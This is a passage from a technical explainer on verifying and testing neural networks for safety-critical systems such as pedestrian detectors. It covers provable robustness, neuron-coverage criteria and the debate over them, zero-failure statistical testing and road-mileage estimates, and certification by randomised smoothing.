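| CIFAR-10, 8/255 | CNN-7 | 57.19% | 35.49% | 1.34% | 35.49–36.83% |
| CIFAR-10, 8/255 | Wide | 57.74% | 34.60% | 1.32% | 34.60–35.92% |
| TinyImageNet, 1/255 | CNN-7 | 41.21% | 27.81% | 2.36% | 27.81–30.17% |
| TinyImageNet, 1/255 | Wide | 41.89% | 28.35% | 4.01% | 28.35–32.36% |

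On CIFAR-10 at 2/255, the wide network could be either more or less robust than CNN-7. Its certified accuracy is almost six points lower, but the possible range of its robust accuracy extends both below and above CNN-7's. If the same proportion of undecided pictures were robust in both networks, the wide network would be more robust whenever that proportion exceeded about 74 per cent.

Every undecided picture is one that the network classifies correctly, because a misclassified picture is already a counterexample. Subtracting the proved and undecided pictures from the correctly classified ones therefore leaves those for which the verifier found a harmful change. They make up 10.92 per cent of pictures for CNN-7 and 10.76 per cent for the wide network. These shares are almost equal, so the gap in certified accuracy comes from how many pictures the verifier left undecided.

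The ranges also overlap in the other two pairs, though only slightly on CIFAR-10 at 8/255, where CNN-7 is probably more robust. Each row covers only one network, and training with another seed could change the order.

More computing time would narrow the ranges, but the 2,994 timeouts across the six networks already amount to about 35 days of computation if run one after another. Kaulen argues that better training for provable robustness has limited practical value if the guarantees take too much computation to establish. A carmaker that chose between two detectors by certified accuracy alone might pick the one that was easier for its verifier to analyse rather than the safer one.

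### The same function in a harder form

Two networks can give the same output for every input and still differ in how hard they are to verify. *Destabilizing Neurons to Generate Challenging Neural Network Verification Benchmarks* (Li and Nguyen, 2025) presents ReluSplitter, a tool that makes such pairs. It selects stable neurons, which are always active or always inactive on the input set, and replaces each with a group that includes two unstable neurons.

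The small network shows how this works. Around the input (0.8, 0), at distance 0.2, both hidden neurons are always active. The sum z1 = x1 + x2 lies between 0.4 and 1.2, and the lowest output is 1.2, which a verifier finds without splitting. ReluSplitter could replace h1 with these three neurons:

- a = ReLU(z1 − 0.8)
- b = ReLU(0.8 − z1)
- h1 = ReLU(a − b + 0.8)

If z1 is 1, then a is 0.2, b is 0 and h1 is still 1. If z1 is 0.5, then a is 0, b is 0.3 and h1 is still 0.5. The rewritten network computes the same function, but a and b can each be active or inactive. With straight-line bounds on these two neurons, the best lower bound on y that a verifier can calculate falls from 1.2 to 1.0. To prove that y is at least 1.1, the verifier would now have to split a neuron.

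Li and Nguyen tested four verifiers on problems that all four could solve before the networks were rewritten, including 41 with digit classifiers. α,β-CROWN took on average 12.6 times as long on the rewritten classifiers, which had extra unstable neurons, but the median increase was only 10 per cent because many of the problems remained trivial. To rule out size as the cause, the researchers also made control networks of the same size without the extra unstable neurons, and α,β-CROWN took only 7 per cent longer on these. With triple the original time limit, NeuralSAT solved all 41 rewritten problems, while α,β-CROWN ran out of time on three and the older verifier Marabou on 13.

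The effect was larger for some convolutional networks. After rewriting, α,β-CROWN or NeuralSAT timed out on 55 problems that had taken less than two minutes before. With a limit of 20 minutes, only seven of them became solvable.

Rewriting a network can also make it easier to verify. Zhong, Wang and Khoo (2023) developed a tool that removes stable neurons and passes the smaller network to the verifier. Marabou ran about 20 per cent faster on Li and Nguyen's larger control networks than on the original digit classifiers, and the researchers couldn't explain why.

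Writing the function in a different form can remove the difficulty. The small network's output always equals the largest of four formulas: 0, x1 + x2, x1 − x2 and 2 × x1. To prove that y is at most 2.5, we only need to check that no formula can exceed 2.5, which takes four easy calculations and no branching. Two-level lattice networks, one of the competition's benchmarks, use this kind of structure. They take the smallest value within each of several groups of linear formulas, then the largest of those values. Special algorithms can verify these networks quickly. The approach becomes impractical if a function needs an enormous number of formulas, and the benchmark's networks have only two inputs.

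Whether a property can be proved therefore depends partly on how the developers express the network. An engineer whose verifier returns "unknown" can try an equivalent form before concluding that the network is at fault. A proof for the equivalent form also holds for the original in exact arithmetic, though the two may round differently on the car's computer.

### Training a network to be provable

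Developers can also change the function itself by training the network to be easier to verify. One method adds a penalty to the loss for every neuron whose computed range includes both positive and negative values. This pushes neurons towards being stable, which leaves the verifier fewer cases to check.

Stability depends on the size of the input region. The small network's hidden neurons are stable around (0.8, 0) up to a distance of 0.4 and unstable beyond it, so a network trained for stability at one distance may be hard to verify at a larger one. Duong and colleagues add that some techniques replace the activation functions of stable neurons after training, in which case a proof applies only to the modified network.

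Another method uses interval arithmetic during training. At every step, the training program computes a range for each output over all permitted changes to the input and treats the worst value in that range as the network's answer. It then adjusts the weights to improve both the guarantee and the answer.

On the small network at (0.8, 0), with distance 0.2, interval arithmetic puts y between 0.8 and 2.4. The true range is 1.2 to 2, so every input gives an alarm, but interval training keeps changing the weights because the computed lower bound is 0.8. It can tighten the range by reducing the weights on x2. If they reach zero, the network computes 2 × ReLU(x1), and interval arithmetic gives exactly 1.2 to 2. The network is then easy to verify, but it ignores x2, even for inputs where x2 should matter. Interval training can therefore reduce accuracy, because it penalises loose bounds as well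 as real weaknesses.

Kaulen's networks come from MTL-IBP, a training method that reduces this effect by combining interval bounds with the worst inputs that an attack can find. The loss of ordinary accuracy is still large. CNN-7 correctly classifies 83.54 per cent of unaltered CIFAR-10 pictures when trained for changes of 2/255, but only 57.19 per cent when trained for 8/255. Certified accuracy also falls, from 66 to 35 per cent. Ladner and colleagues give no score for CNN-7 trained without any robustness requirement, so the full loss of ordinary accuracy is probably larger than these 26 percentage points.

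Training on attacks alone makes a network more robust but does not necessarily make that robustness provable. Bukhari and colleagues trained a second version of their robot's network with an extra loss term that measured how badly the worst input they could find violated the robustness requirement. The new version met the requirement far more often in tests, but NNV's bounds did not improve. The range for the vertical coordinate at the smaller distance widened slightly, from 19–97 to 15–97. The training had used only particular bad inputs, whereas NNV has to bound the output for every input in the set being checked.

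Another approach limits how much each layer can magnify a change in its input. A network's Lipschitz constant is the largest factor by which the whole network can magnify such a change. In the small network, changing each input by at most d changes z1 and z2 by at most 2d each. ReLU never magnifies a change, so the sum of h1 and h2 changes by at most 4d. At (0.8, 0) the output is 0.6 above the alarm threshold, so the alarm cannot switch within a distance of 0.6 / 4, or 0.15. This calculation takes almost no time, but the guaranteed distance is only half the true distance of 0.3.

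Developers can make robustness guarantees more useful by building every layer so that it never magnifies a change in its input. The whole network then can't magnify one either, and the gap between its two highest scores for a picture directly gives a distance within which no change to the picture can alter the network's answer. The restriction also applies where the output should change sharply, such as at the boundary between two similar road signs.

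### Whether to design for proof

Kuper and colleagues argue that developers should take verification into account when they choose an architecture, even if a smaller network is somewhat less accurate. They note that many choices that make a network easier to verify also make it faster and let it use less memory and power. The makers of ACAS Xu replaced one large network with many small ones because of hardware limits, and this also made the later proofs easier. Engineers who write conventional safety-critical software already accept restrictions on their programs so that tools can check them.

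Lost accuracy can itself be a safety problem. At 8/255, CNN-7 misclassifies 43 per cent of ordinary pictures, and its proofs cover only small changes to some of the others. A pedestrian detector with a similar trade-off would miss people in return for guarantees about disturbances that may rarely occur. Bukhari and colleagues also point out that image proofs give no real guarantee for new pictures.

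The objection is currently stronger for image networks, unless the maker expects someone to tamper with the pictures. It is weaker for a network with a few meaningful inputs, such as ACAS Xu with its five measurements, because a proof can cover whole ranges of flight conditions. It is also weaker for monotonicity, which a lender can build into a credit score by requiring all the weights on the paths from an input to the score to be positive. The guarantee then holds for every applicant without a verifier.

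Even that simple design may fit the lender's data badly, because with ReLU and only positive weights on those paths, the score can rise more and more steeply but never level off. The lender can measure the resulting loss of accuracy before deciding whether the guarantee justifies it.

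## Tests guided by activity inside the network

A carmaker that can prove little about its pedestrian detector still has to test it, and needs to know which pictures to use and when to stop. Programmers of conventional software often rely on code coverage, the share of a program's lines or branches that the tests execute, and add tests where it is low. Line coverage reveals very little about a network, as the first section explained.

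DeepXplore (2017), which presented a testing tool of the same name, proposed measuring test coverage by neurons instead of lines of code. Neuron coverage is the share of neurons that at least one test activates. A neuron counts as activated when its output exceeds a chosen threshold, often zero. If each neuron responds to some feature of the input, a test set that leaves many neurons inactive has probably left some of the network's behaviour untested.

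On the small network, the input (1, 0) makes h1 and h2 both equal to 1, so this single test gives 100 per cent neuron coverage. But the network has four activation patterns, each with its own formula for y, and this test exercises only one. It also can't distinguish the network from the one with zero weights on x2, since both output 2 for this input.

The analogy with code has another weakness. A line that a test doesn't execute has no effect on that test's result, but a neuron below the threshold can still affect the output, as *Revisiting Neuron Coverage for DNN Testing* (Yuan, Pang and Wang, 2021) points out. With a threshold of 0.5, h2 counts as inactive at (0.5, 0.25), where its output is 0.25. Without that 0.25, y would be 0.75 instead of 1 and the alarm would not go off.

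Code coverage also relies on the assumption that inputs executing the same code tend to fail or succeed together. Aghababaeyan, Abdellatif and colleagues (2021), in *Black-Box Testing of Deep Neural Networks through Test Case Diversity*, note that adversarial inputs break this assumption. These are inputs that someone has altered very slightly to make the network err, so the network can answer correctly on one picture and incorrectly on an almost identical one.

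### Finer measures of activity

Later criteria are harder for the tests to meet. The four in the middle of this table come from DeepGauge, a set of criteria published in 2018.

| Criterion | What it counts |
|---|---|
| Neuron coverage | Neurons whose output exceeds a threshold in at least one test |
| k-multisection coverage | Sections reached, after dividing each neuron's range on the training data into k equal parts |
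| Boundary coverage | Cases where a neuron's output goes above or below its range on the training data |
| Strong activation coverage | Neurons whose output goes above that range |
| Top-k coverage | Neurons that are among the k most active in their layer in at least one test |
| Sign-sign coverage | Pairs of neurons in adjacent layers for which one is shown to switch the other |
| Surprise coverage | Intervals reached on a scale of how unlike the training data an input is |

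Suppose the values of both hidden neurons in the small network ranged from 0 to 2 on the training data, and k is 4. This gives eight sections, and the input (1, 0) covers two of them. The tests (0.9, 0.9), (0.9, 0.3), (0.9, −0.3) and (0.9, −0.9) cover all eight, but all four give the output 1.8, so a tester could reach 100 per cent k-multisection coverage without checking that the alarm stays off when it should.

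Boundary coverage is meant to reward unusual inputs, but it is measured for each neuron separately. If a faulty sensor reports (1.5, 0), both neurons output 1.5, which is inside their normal range, so boundary coverage misses the fault even though y rises to 3 and no permitted input takes it above 2.

Sign-sign coverage adapts modified condition/decision coverage (MC/DC), a rule that aviation applies to its most critical software. MC/DC requires testers to show that each condition in a decision can change the outcome by itself. Sign-sign coverage treats the sign of a neuron's summed input as the condition and the sign of a neuron in the next layer as the decision. Two tests cover this pair of neurons if both signs differ between the tests while every other neuron in the condition neuron's layer keeps its sign.

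For the small network, we can treat the alarm as the decision. At (−0.8, 0) neither hidden neuron is active and there is no alarm. Only h1 is active at (0.4, 0.8) and only h2 at (0.4, −0.8), and the alarm goes off both times. These three tests satisfy the criterion and produce both outcomes and three of the four activation patterns. On this network, at least, sign-sign coverage is much more demanding than neuron coverage. It is also hard to compute. Yuan and colleagues found it infeasible for modern networks because they have too many neurons. Aghababaeyan and colleagues ran into program errors on most of their networks and could not reproduce the original results on another. Neither team included it in its comparisons.

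Surprise adequacy, introduced in 2019, treats the outputs of a layer as a list of numbers and measures how far that list differs from those produced by the training data. For the faulty reading, the list is (1.5, 1.5). With permitted inputs, h1 and h2 never add up to more than 2, so this list is at least 0.7 away from any that a permitted input produces, and a measure based on distance would register it. Other versions estimate how likely the list is, or allow for correlations between neurons. Surprise coverage divides the scale of surprise values into intervals and counts how many the tests reach. The tester has to choose where the scale ends and how many intervals it has.

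### How a test generator uses coverage

Besides scoring an existing test set, coverage can guide a program that makes new tests. Such a generator typically works like this:

1. It starts with a few inputs, called seeds, and records what they cover.
2. It picks a seed and changes it slightly, for example by making a picture darker or rotating it.
3. It runs the network on the new input and checks the answer. Since nobody has labelled the new picture, the generator either assumes that the right answer hasn't changed or compares several networks trained for the same task.
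4. If the answer looks wrong, it saves the input as a failure.
5. If the input covers something new, it becomes another seed. Otherwise the generator discards it.

The generator repeats steps 2 to 5 until it runs out of time.

The fifth step can help reveal a difference between the small network and the version that ignores x2, which computes y = 2 × ReLU(x1). At the seed (0.4, 0.2), both output 0.8. Suppose the generator counts activation patterns and next tries (0.4, 0.5). The first network outputs 0.9 and the second 0.8, so neither raises an alarm. But h2 switches off in the first network, which is a new pattern, so the generator keeps the input. Changing that input to (0.4, 0.7) gives 1.1 and 0.8, and only the first network raises an alarm. If the generator had used neuron coverage instead, it would have discarded (0.4, 0.5), because the seed already activates both neurons.

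DeepXplore compares networks in this way, but it follows gradients instead of changing inputs at random. It searches for inputs that both make the networks disagree and activate neurons that no earlier test has activated. DeepXplore reported thousands of wrong behaviours in networks trained on five datasets, including cases where a self-driving car would have hit a guard rail.

Failures found this way are useful evidence if the altered picture is realistic and someone has confirmed the right answer. They don't show that coverage helped to find them, because a generator that searched only for disagreement would also find some. Comparing networks also fails to reveal errors that all of them make, such as missing the same pedestrian, because their outputs then agree.

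### Coverage and robustness

Researchers began to test the analogy directly in 2019. In *There is Limited Correlation between Coverage and Robustness for Deep Neural Networks*, Dong, Liu and colleagues (2019) trained 25 image classifiers on CIFAR-10 or MNIST, a collection of handwritten digits. They attacked each classifier with three methods and retrained it three times, each time adding the adversarial pictures from one method. This gave them 100 networks and took more than 6,100 hours of GPU time.

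They compared coverage with two measures of robustness, the Lipschitz constant (described in the previous section) and the CLEVER score, a statistical estimate of how far a picture can change before the network might misclassify it. Their main statistic, Kendall's rank correlation, is 1 if the network with higher coverage is the more robust one in every pair, and −1 if it is the less robust one in every pair.

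Neuron coverage had a negative correlation with the CLEVER score, between −0.16 and −0.29, which means that the network with higher coverage had the lower CLEVER score in roughly 58 to 65 per cent of pairs. Neuron coverage had no significant correlation with the Lipschitz constant. The only positive correlation was a weak one between strong activation coverage and the CLEVER score on CIFAR-10.

This comparison doesn't settle whether coverage is a good guide to testing. Dong and colleagues ran the same test pictures through every network, so differences in coverage came from the networks, not the tests. Programmers would not expect a program to have fewer bugs just because a fixed set of tests executed more of its code.

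Dong and colleagues' retraining experiment, which is closer to how developers would use coverage, tested whether covering more of a network leads to a better one. Adversarial images that raised coverage more did not improve robustness more after retraining, whichever criterion was used, and for top-k coverage on CIFAR-10 the relationship was negative. They suggest this is because retraining can produce a rather different network, whereas fixing a bug leaves the rest of a program unchanged.

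### Coverage and faults

Harel-Canada and colleagues asked in 2020 whether neuron coverage is a meaningful measure. According to *Revisiting "Revisiting Neuron Coverage for DNN Testing"* (Kim, Humbatova and colleagues, 2026), they found that raising coverage can make test inputs less natural, and that coverage can even correlate negatively with fault detection. With unnatural inputs, a carmaker's engineers would spend time on images that a car's camera would never record.

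Aghababaeyan and colleagues used only natural pictures. Because a network may misclassify a hundred similar pictures for one reason, they grouped the misclassified pictures into clusters and counted each cluster as one fault. To check this grouping, they retrained two networks on 85 per cent of the pictures in one cluster at a time, using the ten largest clusters for each network. On average, the retrained networks correctly classified 67 and 69 per cent of the remaining pictures in that cluster, but only 28 and 30 per cent of the pictures in other clusters. The clusters therefore seem to reflect partly separate causes.

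The researchers then drew 60 random samples of test pictures at each of five sizes, from 100 to 1,000 pictures, for each of six combinations of network and dataset. In each of these 30 settings, they checked whether samples with higher coverage revealed more faults.

Coverage has been compared with geometric diversity, which doesn't use the tested network. A separate, pretrained network turns each picture into a list of feature values, and the diversity is the square of the volume that these lists span. With two pictures and two features, the volume is an area. The lists (1, 0) and (0, 1) span an area of 1, so the diversity is 1. The lists (1, 0) and (0.9, 0.1) are nearly parallel and span an area of 0.1, so the diversity is 0.01.

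| Measure | Settings with a significant positive correlation with faults, out of 30 |
|---|---|
| Geometric diversity | 30 |
| Standard deviation of the features | 10 |
| k-multisection coverage | 5 |
| Top-k coverage | 4 |
| Surprise coverage, by likelihood | 3 |
| Neuron coverage | 2 |
| Boundary coverage | 2 |
| Strong activation coverage | 2 |
| Surprise coverage, by distance | 0 |

Aghababaeyan and colleagues conclude that coverage and faults are not correlated, but their figures fit a very weak relationship slightly better. The seven coverage measures had 18 significant positive results in 210 settings, and chance alone would produce about five. The results are not independent, though, because every measure was applied to the same samples. Even if the relationship is real, it appears in fewer than one setting in ten, so it is of little use to a tester.

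Geometric diversity did much better, but its correlations were modest too, ranging from 0.25 to 0.39 in the 20 settings that used a 12-layer network on CIFAR-10 and three small networks on digits and clothing. A diverse sample tends to reveal more faults than a uniform one of the same size, though there will be many exceptions. The networks were small by current standards, so the result may not hold for a detector trained on millions of street scenes.

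### A measure for whole layers

Yuan and colleagues accepted much of the criticism of neuron coverage and blamed its faults on how the criteria treat neurons. Most existing criteria divide each neuron's continuous output into a few states and ignore how neurons in the same layer vary together. The team listed eight requirements for a better criterion, including that it should describe continuous outputs, account for correlations and have no settings for the tester to choose. They then proposed Neural Coverage (NLC), which meets all eight.

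NLC measures how widely the outputs of a layer vary across the test set. For each neuron it calculates the variance, the average squared distance from the neuron's mean output. For each pair of neurons it calculates the covariance, which is positive if their outputs tend to rise together and negative if one tends to fall as the other rises. In a layer of m neurons, these numbers form an m × m table. The layer's score is the average absolute value of the entries, and NLC adds up the scores of all the layers.

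On the small network, the tests (1, 1) and (1, −1) give hidden outputs of (2, 0) and (0, 2). Both hidden neurons have mean 1 and variance 1, and their covariance is −1, so the layer scores 1. The output y is 2 in both tests, so its variance is zero and it adds nothing to the score. If we add the test (1, 0), which gives (1, 1), the variances fall to 2/3 and the covariance becomes −2/3. The score drops to 0.67, even though the new test is the only one that activates both neurons at once.

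Yuan and colleagues knew that variance can fall in this way, so their program updates the score only when a new input raises it. Kim and colleagues object that the score then depends on the order of the tests. If (1, 0) comes last, the program discards it and the score stays at 1. If it comes first, the other two tests raise the score to 0.25 and then to 0.67.

To see whether this matters in practice, Kim and colleagues shuffled the test pictures 20 times for each of three image classifiers on two datasets. The lowest score was between 0.8 and 4.2 per cent below the highest on CIFAR-10, and between 7.5 and 10.4 per cent below it on ImageNet, a much larger collection of photographs. The last layer contributed more than 89 per cent of the total in every case, although the measure is intended to reflect all the layers.

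The reviewers' main objection is that NLC isn't a coverage criterion. A coverage criterion should define what the tests have to achieve, its value should never fall when a tester adds a test, and it should have a maximum so that the tester knows when to stop. NLC has no maximum. Two of the reviewers had helped devise a rival measure, surprise adequacy, but anyone can check these objections by arithmetic.

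Kim and colleagues suggest replacing the average with the determinant of the table, which measures the volume the outputs spread over. They acknowledge that this would not solve the main problems. The determinant is also zero if a layer has at least as many neurons as there are tests, or contains a dead neuron, so it would need adjusting before testers could use it on a large network.

### Disagreement over what makes a good test set

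The two teams also disagree about how to judge a criterion. Yuan and colleagues built test sets that they thought had an obvious order of quality. In their ranking for image classifiers, the best was the ordinary test set of at least 10,000 pictures. The worst was a set of the same size made by adding faint noise to just 100 of those pictures, and the middle one had ten times as many noisy copies of the same 100.

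They did the same for a network that classifies film reviews as positive or negative, shuffling the words of 100 texts to make the copies. NLC gave increases of 1,280, 133 and 11 over the training data, in the expected order. Ten earlier criteria, tried in 26 settings, produced that order only once. Neuron coverage with a threshold of 0.25 rose more for both sets of shuffled texts than for the real ones.

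A film-review classifier gives one answer per text, but a language model that generates replies runs the same neurons for every token. A few long replies could therefore activate most of the neurons, and plain neuron coverage would probably reach its maximum before the tests included many kinds of request.

Kim and colleagues reply that the order of the test sets isn't obvious, because diversity depends on how one measures it. They compared how often neurons in a CIFAR-10 classifier reached different output levels. By this measure, a set of noisy copies of 100 random pictures differed only slightly from the full test set. When all 100 pictures came from one cluster of similar pictures, the difference was almost 200 times as large.

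This shows that a small sample can reproduce a network's average activity, but not that noisy copies of 100 street scenes would test a detector as well as 10,000 separate scenes. If none of the 100 shows a wheelchair, adding noise won't produce one. Yuan and colleagues' ordering is closer to what a safety engineer needs on this point.

Their second ordering is harder to defend. They ranked the ordinary test set above a smaller set of adversarially altered pictures that the network still classified correctly, because these pictures revealed no errors. Kim and colleagues compared ordinary and altered pictures on 101 mutants, versions of a network with deliberately introduced faults. The ordinary pictures exposed 44 mutants and the altered ones 46. The difference is small, but it shows that pictures near the boundary between two classes can be useful even if the current network classifies them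 correctly, because it may get them wrong after retraining.

### Choosing and ranking tests

Supporters of structural measures can accept that no percentage shows when testing is complete and still argue that the measures help find useful tests. Yuan and colleagues used NLC to guide a generator and report that it found more errors, and more varied ones, with more natural-looking pictures. Kim and colleagues call this part of the study properly designed, though they did not replicate it. They agree that a measure such as NLC may be useful for guiding generators and comparing test sets, although the problem remains that its value can fall.

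The same argument applies to selecting pictures for people to label. A carmaker may have a million unlabelled pictures from its test vehicles and the money to label a thousand. Surprise adequacy can rank them without labels, so it could put a picture of a pedestrian carrying a mattress ahead of one of another ordinary crossing. The weak results for surprise coverage do not rule this out, because ranking single pictures is a different task from scoring a whole set.

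The case for selection still rests mostly on argument rather than experiment. Aghababaeyan and colleagues measured correlations in random samples and deliberately did not study selection. A fair trial would give each method the same labelling budget and count the distinct faults it found. The methods would have to include random choice, geometric diversity and a simple ranking by the detector's uncertainty. If surprise adequacy didn't find more faults than these, there would be little reason to examine the neurons when selecting tests.

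Tests chosen for being unusual also can't be used to estimate how often the detector fails on the road, since that requires a sample representative of real driving conditions.

### Reading a coverage figure

If a supplier reports that its tests reached 95 per cent neuron coverage of a pedestrian detector, the carmaker can conclude that, for 95 of every 100 neurons counted, at least one test pushed the neuron's output above the threshold. The figure applies only to that set of weights, and it means little without the threshold. On the film-review network, the real test set added 0.012 per cent coverage at a threshold of 0.25 and 2.191 per cent at 0.75.

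The carmaker cannot conclude from coverage that the detector gave the right answers, because a test adds to coverage as soon as the network has run, whether or not anyone checks the output. Nor can the carmaker conclude that the tests match the requirements, because nobody has shown which neurons, if any, correspond to dusk or to a partly hidden child. The evidence so far gives no good reason to expect a detector with 95 per cent coverage to be more robust than one with 80 per cent.

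A low figure can be more useful. If some training pictures activate a neuron strongly and no test does, the engineers can look at those pictures and see what the test set lacks, such as cyclists at night. This works only for things in the training data. If all the training pictures came from cars, it would not reveal that the test set lacks views from a truck's higher camera.

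## Statistical evidence from sampled inputs

To estimate how often a pedestrian detector fails, a carmaker needs test pictures that represent what its cars will meet on the road. It can then run the detector on them and count the mistakes. This does not require examining the layers or weights, so the method works for a network of any size.

Suppose the detector finds 950 of 1,000 pedestrians in data that the developers held back from training and tuning. The estimated miss rate is 5 per cent, but another 1,000 pedestrians would give a slightly different figure. The standard error is √(0.05 × 0.95 / 1,000), or about 0.7 percentage points. A 95 per cent confidence interval extends 1.96 standard errors either side of the estimate, from 3.6 to 6.4 per cent. If testers repeated the whole procedure many times, about 95 per cent of their intervals would contain the true rate. Testing on four times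 as many pedestrians would halve the interval's width.

The calculation assumes that each pedestrian is an independent draw. If the 1,000 pedestrians come from 50 journeys, many of them share the same street and light, and the uncertainty is larger than calculated. The calculation also assumes that future pedestrians resemble the sample.

A held-out test measures a network's total error rate but doesn't separate the causes. *What, Indeed, is an Achievable Provable Guarantee for Learning-Enabled Safety Critical Systems* (Bensalem, Cheng and colleagues, 2023) splits that rate into three parts. The first arises because training did not find the best weights for the architecture, and the second because even the best weights would leave some errors. The rest is unavoidable, for example because two people would label the same dark shape differently. Developers therefore can't tell from a poor score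 whether to retrain the network or redesign it.

### When no test fails

Safety engineers often want to know what they can claim if a system passes every test. If a network fails each independent trial with probability p, it passes n trials in a row with probability (1 − p)^n. For 95 per cent confidence that the failure rate is below p, the engineers need enough trials that a network with failure rate p would have at most a 5 per cent chance of passing them all:

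(1 − p)^n ≤ 0.05

Taking logarithms gives n ≥ ln(0.05) / ln(1 − p). For small p, ln(1 − p) is close to −p, and ln(0.05) is about −3, so n must be at least about 3/p. To show that a detector misses fewer than one pedestrian in 1,000, the carmaker needs to test it on about 3,000 pedestrians without a miss.

If the detector misses one pedestrian, the carmaker can still make the same claim, but only with a test of about 4,700 pedestrians. The engineers have to choose the test size and the permitted number of misses beforehand, because a team that keeps testing until the result looks good will pass too many bad detectors. If they retrain the detector to correct the miss, they must start again with new pictures.

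### One failure in a billion hours

By the same rule, testing can't establish the reliability that aviation demands. To show that a system fails less than once in a billion hours, engineers would have to run it for three billion hours without a failure. That is about 342,000 years for one copy, or 34 years for 10,000 copies running at once.

Ricky Butler and George Finelli of NASA's Langley Research Center made this argument about conventional software in their 1993 paper *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software*. They used an even stricter requirement, a failure probability of one in a billion for a ten-hour flight. A program that just met it would fail on average once in ten billion hours, or 1.14 million years. If the program received ten inputs a second, its probability of failure on each input would have to be below 2.8 × 10^−15.

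One proposed way to shorten the test is to record how the failure rate falls as engineers remove bugs, then extrapolate. In one program the failure rate per input fell from 0.98 after one fix to 0.0008 after six. The trend implied that the engineers would have to remove 23 bugs to meet the requirement, and that the last of these would take about 340,000 years of testing to appear. Extrapolation is even harder to justify for a neural network, because retraining to correct one mistake can introduce others.

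Testing faster than real time helps only if the system receives inputs rarely. By Butler and Finelli's calculation, a system that receives one input a day would need 1.3 years of testing if each test took a tenth of a second. A car's detector receives 30 images a second. A computer may process recorded images faster than that, but the carmaker still has to record them and determine the correct output for each.

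Another approach is to use several systems and rely on them not failing together. Two detectors that each miss one pedestrian in 1,000 would both miss only one in a million if their errors were independent. Butler and Finelli cite an experiment by Knight and Leveson, who ran 27 versions of the same program on a million inputs. The versions failed together far more often than they would have if their errors were independent. Two detectors trained on similar pictures will probably miss some of the same pedestrians too. The carmaker would need another very long test to show that they rarely fail together.

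Butler and Finelli conclude that engineers must either accept a much lower reliability requirement or give up measuring reliability by experiment. Littlewood likewise argues in *The Problems of Assessing Software Reliability* that only "relatively modest" claims of reliability can be scientifically justified. The functional-safety standard IEC 61508 recommends statistical testing, with the caveat that it can hardly demonstrate ultra-high reliability, according to *Software Reliability and the Misuse of Statistics*.

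### Road deaths

The safety target for cars is less strict than for airliners because human drivers have more accidents. In the United States, 1.09 people died per 100 million miles driven in 2013. In *Driving to Safety* (2016), a RAND Corporation report, Kalra and Paddock applied the zero-failure rule to this rate. A driverless fleet would have to cover about 275 million miles without a death to show with 95 per cent confidence that its death rate was lower than that of human drivers. A hundred cars driving day and night at 25 miles per hour would take 12.5 years to cover that distance. Google's test cars had covered about 1.3 million miles by 2015.

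Injuries are about 70 times as common as deaths, so the same rule gives about 3.9 million miles without an injury. Measuring the death rate takes much longer than showing that it lies below a limit. Kalra and Paddock calculate that the fleet would have to drive until about 96 deaths had occurred to estimate the rate to within 20 per cent. At the human death rate, that means 8.8 billion miles, or 400 years for the hundred cars.

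*Automated Driving System Safety* (2020) objects that such mileage estimates use the Gaussian distribution, which is inaccurate when there are few crashes. This doesn't affect the figure of 275 million miles, which comes from the exact formula above, and it has little effect on the figure of 8.8 billion, because the Gaussian approximation works well for 96 deaths.

The size of the fleet matters more. *Autonomous Vehicle Safety*, a post on a system-safety mailing list, questions the calculation's assumption of only a hundred cars. If 100,000 cars each drove an hour a day for 250 days a year, they would cover 275 million miles in just over five months and 8.8 billion miles in 14 years. But a company with 100,000 cars on public roads has already decided that they are safe enough, so this evidence comes too late for that decision. The company would also have to leave the software unchanged for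 those five months, or argue that each update made the cars no less safe.

Each mile driven on the road tests the whole car, including its brakes and any safety driver, while each held-out image tests only the detector. The same statistical calculation applies to both, but a good result on one doesn't imply a good result on the other.

### A vote among noisy copies

Sampling can also support a claim about every input near a given one, much like a local robustness proof. The method, randomised smoothing, builds a new classifier around an existing one:

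1. It makes many copies of the input and adds random Gaussian noise with standard deviation σ to every value in each copy.
2. The original classifier assigns a class to each noisy copy.
3. The smoothed classifier returns the class with the most votes.

Cohen, Rosenfeld and Kolter (2019), in *Certified Adversarial Robustness via Randomized Smoothing*, proved how far anyone can change the input without changing the winner. Suppose the winning class gets a noisy copy's vote with probability at least p, where p is more than a half. Then the smoothed classifier gives the same answer for every input within a straight-line distance of

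R = σΦ⁻¹(p).

A normally distributed quantity has probability p of falling below the point Φ⁻¹(p) standard deviations above its mean. For p = 0.99, Φ⁻¹(p) is 2.33, so σ = 0.5 gives a radius of about 1.16.

An attacker who moves the picture also moves the whole cloud of noisy copies around it. The proof uses the most vulnerable classifier that could have produced the same p, which has a flat boundary at right angles to that movement. The centre of the cloud starts Φ⁻¹(p) standard deviations from this boundary, and the winning class keeps its majority until the centre reaches it. With any other classifier that has the same p, the attacker has to move the picture at least as far to end that majority.

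The small network's alarm at (0.8, 0) gives a simple check of the certified radius. The nearest part of the boundary is the line x1 = 0.5, which is 0.3 away. With σ = 0.1, the alarm stays on unless the noise lowers x1 by more than three standard deviations, so p is about 0.99865 and the radius is 0.1 × 3, or 0.3. This equals the true distance, and the calculation needs only the votes. With more noise, the samples would reach the bends in the boundary and the radius would no longer exactly match the distance. The certificate applies to the smoothed classifier, which can give different answers from the original, so the carmaker has to put the smoothed version in the car.

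Nobody can calculate p exactly for a large network, so Cohen and colleagues estimate it. Their procedure uses 100 noisy copies to guess the winning class and another 100,000 to calculate a lower bound on p with 99.9 per cent confidence. If that bound isn't above a half, the procedure abstains. If the network assigns 99,000 of the 100,000 copies to the winning class, the bound is about 0.989, and the radius for σ = 0.5 is less than 0.02 smaller than it would be using the observed share of 0.99.

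The sample size also limits the radius. Even if all 100,000 copies agree, the zero-failure rule at 99.9 per cent confidence gives a lower bound on p of only 0.001^(1/100,000), or about 0.99993. Since Φ⁻¹(0.99993) is about 3.8, the certified radius cannot exceed about 3.8σ for any picture. Cohen and colleagues say that about 100,000 copies are enough for 4σ, but their formula requires about 218,000. A radius of 5σ would require 24 million copies. More noise raises the limit but makes the pictures harder to recognise.

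### Results on large image networks

Smoothing was the first method to give robustness guarantees for ImageNet classifiers. The main improvement since then came in 2022, when Carlini and colleagues put a diffusion model, the kind of network behind many image generators, in front of the classifier to remove the noise that smoothing adds. Hedayatnia, Tavassolipour and colleagues (2025), in *Robustifying Diffusion-Denoised Smoothing Against Covariate Shift*, improved on this by training the classifier on denoised images whose noise they chose to confuse it. The table gives certified accuracy on ImageNet, using the best noise level for each distance.

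| Distance | Cohen, 2019 | Carlini, 2022 | Hedayatnia, 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 49% | 68% | 74% |
| 1.0 | 37% | 59% | 64% |
| 2.0 | 19% | 39% | 40% |
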